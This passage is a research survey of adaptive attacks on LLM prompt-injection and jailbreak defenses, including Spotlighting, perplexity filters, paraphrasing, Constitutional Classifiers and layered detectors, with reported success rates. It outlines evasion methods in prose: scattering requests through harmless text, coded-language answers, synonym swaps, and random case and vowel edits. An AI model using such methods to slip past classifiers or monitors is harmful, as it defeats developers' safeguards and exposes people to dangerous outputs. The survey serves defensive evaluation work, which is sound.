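Shi and colleagues tested a version of Spotlighting that does change the input, by inserting a special token after every eight characters of untrusted text. They found that it works mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, which makes it similar to retokenization. On Gemini 2.0, it lowered the success rate of Beam Search's odd strings from 98.6% to 13.0%, but the rate rose to 64.8% when they ran the search against the defended model. Of the two attacks that use readable text, Actor Critic's success rate fell to 18.0% and then rose to 82.4% after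 adapting, while TAP's was 75.2% before adapting and 82.2% afterward.

The inserted tokens roughly double the length of the untrusted text. The researchers expect this defense to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word, so breaking up the text would disrupt it less.

The strongest defense in the same study uses a separate model to judge whether the main model's next action is plausible. This separate model receives only the user's request and the proposed action, not the attacker's text. If the user asked for a summary and the main model is about to send an email, the action fails the check. The best adaptive attack got past this defense 3.0% of the time. The defense may miss an attack whose goal resembles the user's, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often it blocks legitimate actions. It also can't help much against jailbreaks,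 because the user is the attacker and the model's answer matches the request.

In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested perplexity filtering and paraphrasing with gradient attacks, which add a string to the injected instruction (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). They used 100 test cases and two small open models, and gave the attacker full access to both the model and the defense. With no added string and no defense, the injected instruction worked 56% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 9% on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the success rate against each defense, first with strings made for the undefended model and then with strings made for the defense.

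| Defense | Model | Ordinary strings | Adapted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Zhan and colleagues attacked the paraphraser with the two-step method that Jain and colleagues had demonstrated on a single example in 2023. They found that it can work about half the time or more, at least when the attacker has the paraphraser's parameters. They attacked the perplexity filter with readable strings built using Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN. The filter flagged only 1% of these strings, compared with 65% of ordinary GCG strings.

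These results are strong, but the researchers had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. They optimized a separate string for each test case, which required knowing what the user would ask. The filter they attacked scored the perplexity of the whole text, making it easier to evade than the windowed filter that did best in 2023. They also attacked each defense separately and note that combinations might be stronger.

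*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studies attacks on systems that look up documents to answer a user's question. The attacker tries to get a planted document into the top five results. The paper reports that paraphrasing the question typically lowered the attacker's success by less than 10%, and that optimizing the document for several paraphrases at once restored that success on all 11 collections tested. This defense changes only the user's question, not the attacker's text, so its failure is weak evidence about paraphrasing a malicious prompt.

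The filter in *MINE* (2026) judges the relevance of each short span of a document. In an adaptive test, the attacker knew the whole method and planted two passages that matched the document's topic. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one collection and 23.2% on a version with longer documents. The system still answered 85% of questions correctly on the first collection but only 65% on the longer documents. The attack success rates are much lower than those in the 2025 tests, but they come from one attack designed by the filter's developers.

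*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that first compares a prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. In its adaptive test, a language model replaced words with synonyms to make each prompt less similar to those in the store. Of 1,440 altered prompts, 232 passed this comparison, 48 also passed the next check, and 20, or 1.4%, jailbroke the model. But 4.9% of the original prompts had worked unchanged, and an attacker could have used those, so 4.9% is the better estimate of the attack success rate. The test program stopped as soon as a prompt passed the first stage and had no feedback from the later ones, so it adapted to only part of the defense.

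### Better searches for text

Jain and colleagues asked in 2023 about better text searches. These have since appeared, but most don't use gradients. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks unreliable because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects on a model. They recommend attacks that work directly with text, in which a language model or a person proposes the wording.

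They ran the gradient attack against only one defense, RPO, which adds optimized text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning, so their own experiments don't show that gradient attacks fail. Together with the results of Zhan and colleagues, this suggests that gradient attacks can work well when the attacker has full access to a small model. Their main drawbacks are that they need this access, take a lot of computation and require careful tuning for each target.

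An attack that uses a language model to propose wording needs only the target's responses and perhaps a score, and it tends to produce text that a perplexity filter would miss. Nasr and colleagues' published examples mostly read like office notices, system messages or requests for help with fiction. The search program also tried ciphers, other languages and unusual formats, but the researchers noticed no strategy that was new to them. The search attack requires a publicly available model and a few hundred queries. The reinforcement learning attack takes more resources because the attacker has to train a model that has no safety training.

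Shi and colleagues found that even random edits could make an injected instruction more effective against Gemini 2.0. The simple instruction they started with worked on 4% of held-out prompts. A program randomly changed the case of letters and dropped vowels, keeping the most successful version at each step. After 100 steps, the instruction worked on 32%. Lower-casing the text would undo the case changes but not restore the missing vowels. The researchers didn't test this kind of defense.

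### Classifiers around deployed models

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an input classifier and an output classifier trained on prompts and answers generated by a language model. The model generates examples for each kind of content listed as permitted or forbidden in a written "constitution". The output classifier scores an answer while the protected model is generating it and can stop the answer partway.

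The system is designed mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues reason that people without expertise would need help with many steps of a task such as making a weapon, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would therefore be of little use to them.

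In the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get a protected model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. Over an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

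The version that human attackers tested refused far more requests than later ones. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. The evidence from human attackers therefore applies to the earlier, stricter version.

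*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in further tests. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also ask for the answer in coded language that the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the prompt. These methods make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The researchers worry that attackers could find other disguises that weaken the model less.

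Their solution is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Because this took 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, they added a cheap first stage that examines everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more expensive classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads values the model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two results:

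score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

The table compares four systems. A serious jailbreak got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A universal jailbreak did so for all eight.

| System | Added computation (old system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Universal jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
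|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 4 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 1 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 0 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and easy to measure. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break per query, the last would still do this well about 15% of the time by chance. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

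Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Some of the refused prompts were presumably real attacks, so the false positive rate is probably lower.

OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first is a fast classifier that recognizes high-risk topics such as biology, and the second examines those conversations more closely. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak. Google trained Gemini 2.5 itself to ignore injected instructions, using attacks that had succeeded in its own automated tests. Shi and colleagues add that the public version of Gemini has further guardrails, which they left out of their tests.

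An input classifier is input preprocessing in the broad sense because it filters prompts. Unlike a perplexity filter, it classifies a prompt by the request it contains, so it can detect a harmful request in fluent language. None of these published designs rewrites a user's prompt before it reaches the model, although Anthropic withholds some details for security.

Rewriting has moved to the training stage, where Anthropic's developers paraphrase and disguise the classifiers' examples without changing their labels. Instead of reducing each disguised version t(x) to a normal form, they teach the classifier f to satisfy

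f(t(x)) = f(x)

directly. Harmless prompts then reach the model unchanged and nobody waits for a paraphrase. But there is no guarantee that the classifier will recognize a disguise unlike those in its training data.

### Combining layers

Developers combine safeguards hoping one will catch what another misses. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. An adaptive attacker reduces the benefit of combining detectors by searching for prompts that both miss.

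Layers should help more when they work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. The probe and a separate classifier had less correlated scores than two separate classifiers did, and stopped more attacks when combined. However, the test was static, and the researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to evaluate it. Equal weights worked almost as well, so the choice of weights probably made little difference.

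Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several detectors combined. They don't give separate success rates for the combinations, so it is unclear how much harder the extra detectors made the attack. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

The search program in those tests received each detector's confidence score, which showed whether a change had helped. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually sees only a refusal, and the company may close an account that keeps triggering its classifiers. These limits should slow an automated search, but they don't make an attack impossible. The human contestants succeeded against every defense with only limited feedback.

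### The effort needed for a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures safeguards by how long experts take to defeat them. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, found universal jailbreaks for every system it had examined. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse from one model. Getting such answers from another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method.

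This is roughly a 40-fold increase, but it compares only two systems. The institute credits better safety training, added monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so the increase doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert, but an expert could publish a jailbreak for others to use until the company blocked it.

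Safeguards are much weaker outside the fields that companies protect most heavily. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Classifiers trained on weapons questions may not flag requests about fraud. This gap matters less for the most dangerous topics, because an attacker who wants information on one of them can't get around the classifier by changing the subject.

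More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. The institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on a science test and their resistance to attacks, with the scores accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. The same mismatch limits decoders for encoded requests.

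Classifiers around a model also protect it only while its developer controls access. Anyone who downloads the model's parameters can run it without the classifiers and easily remove its trained refusals. According to Davies, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.
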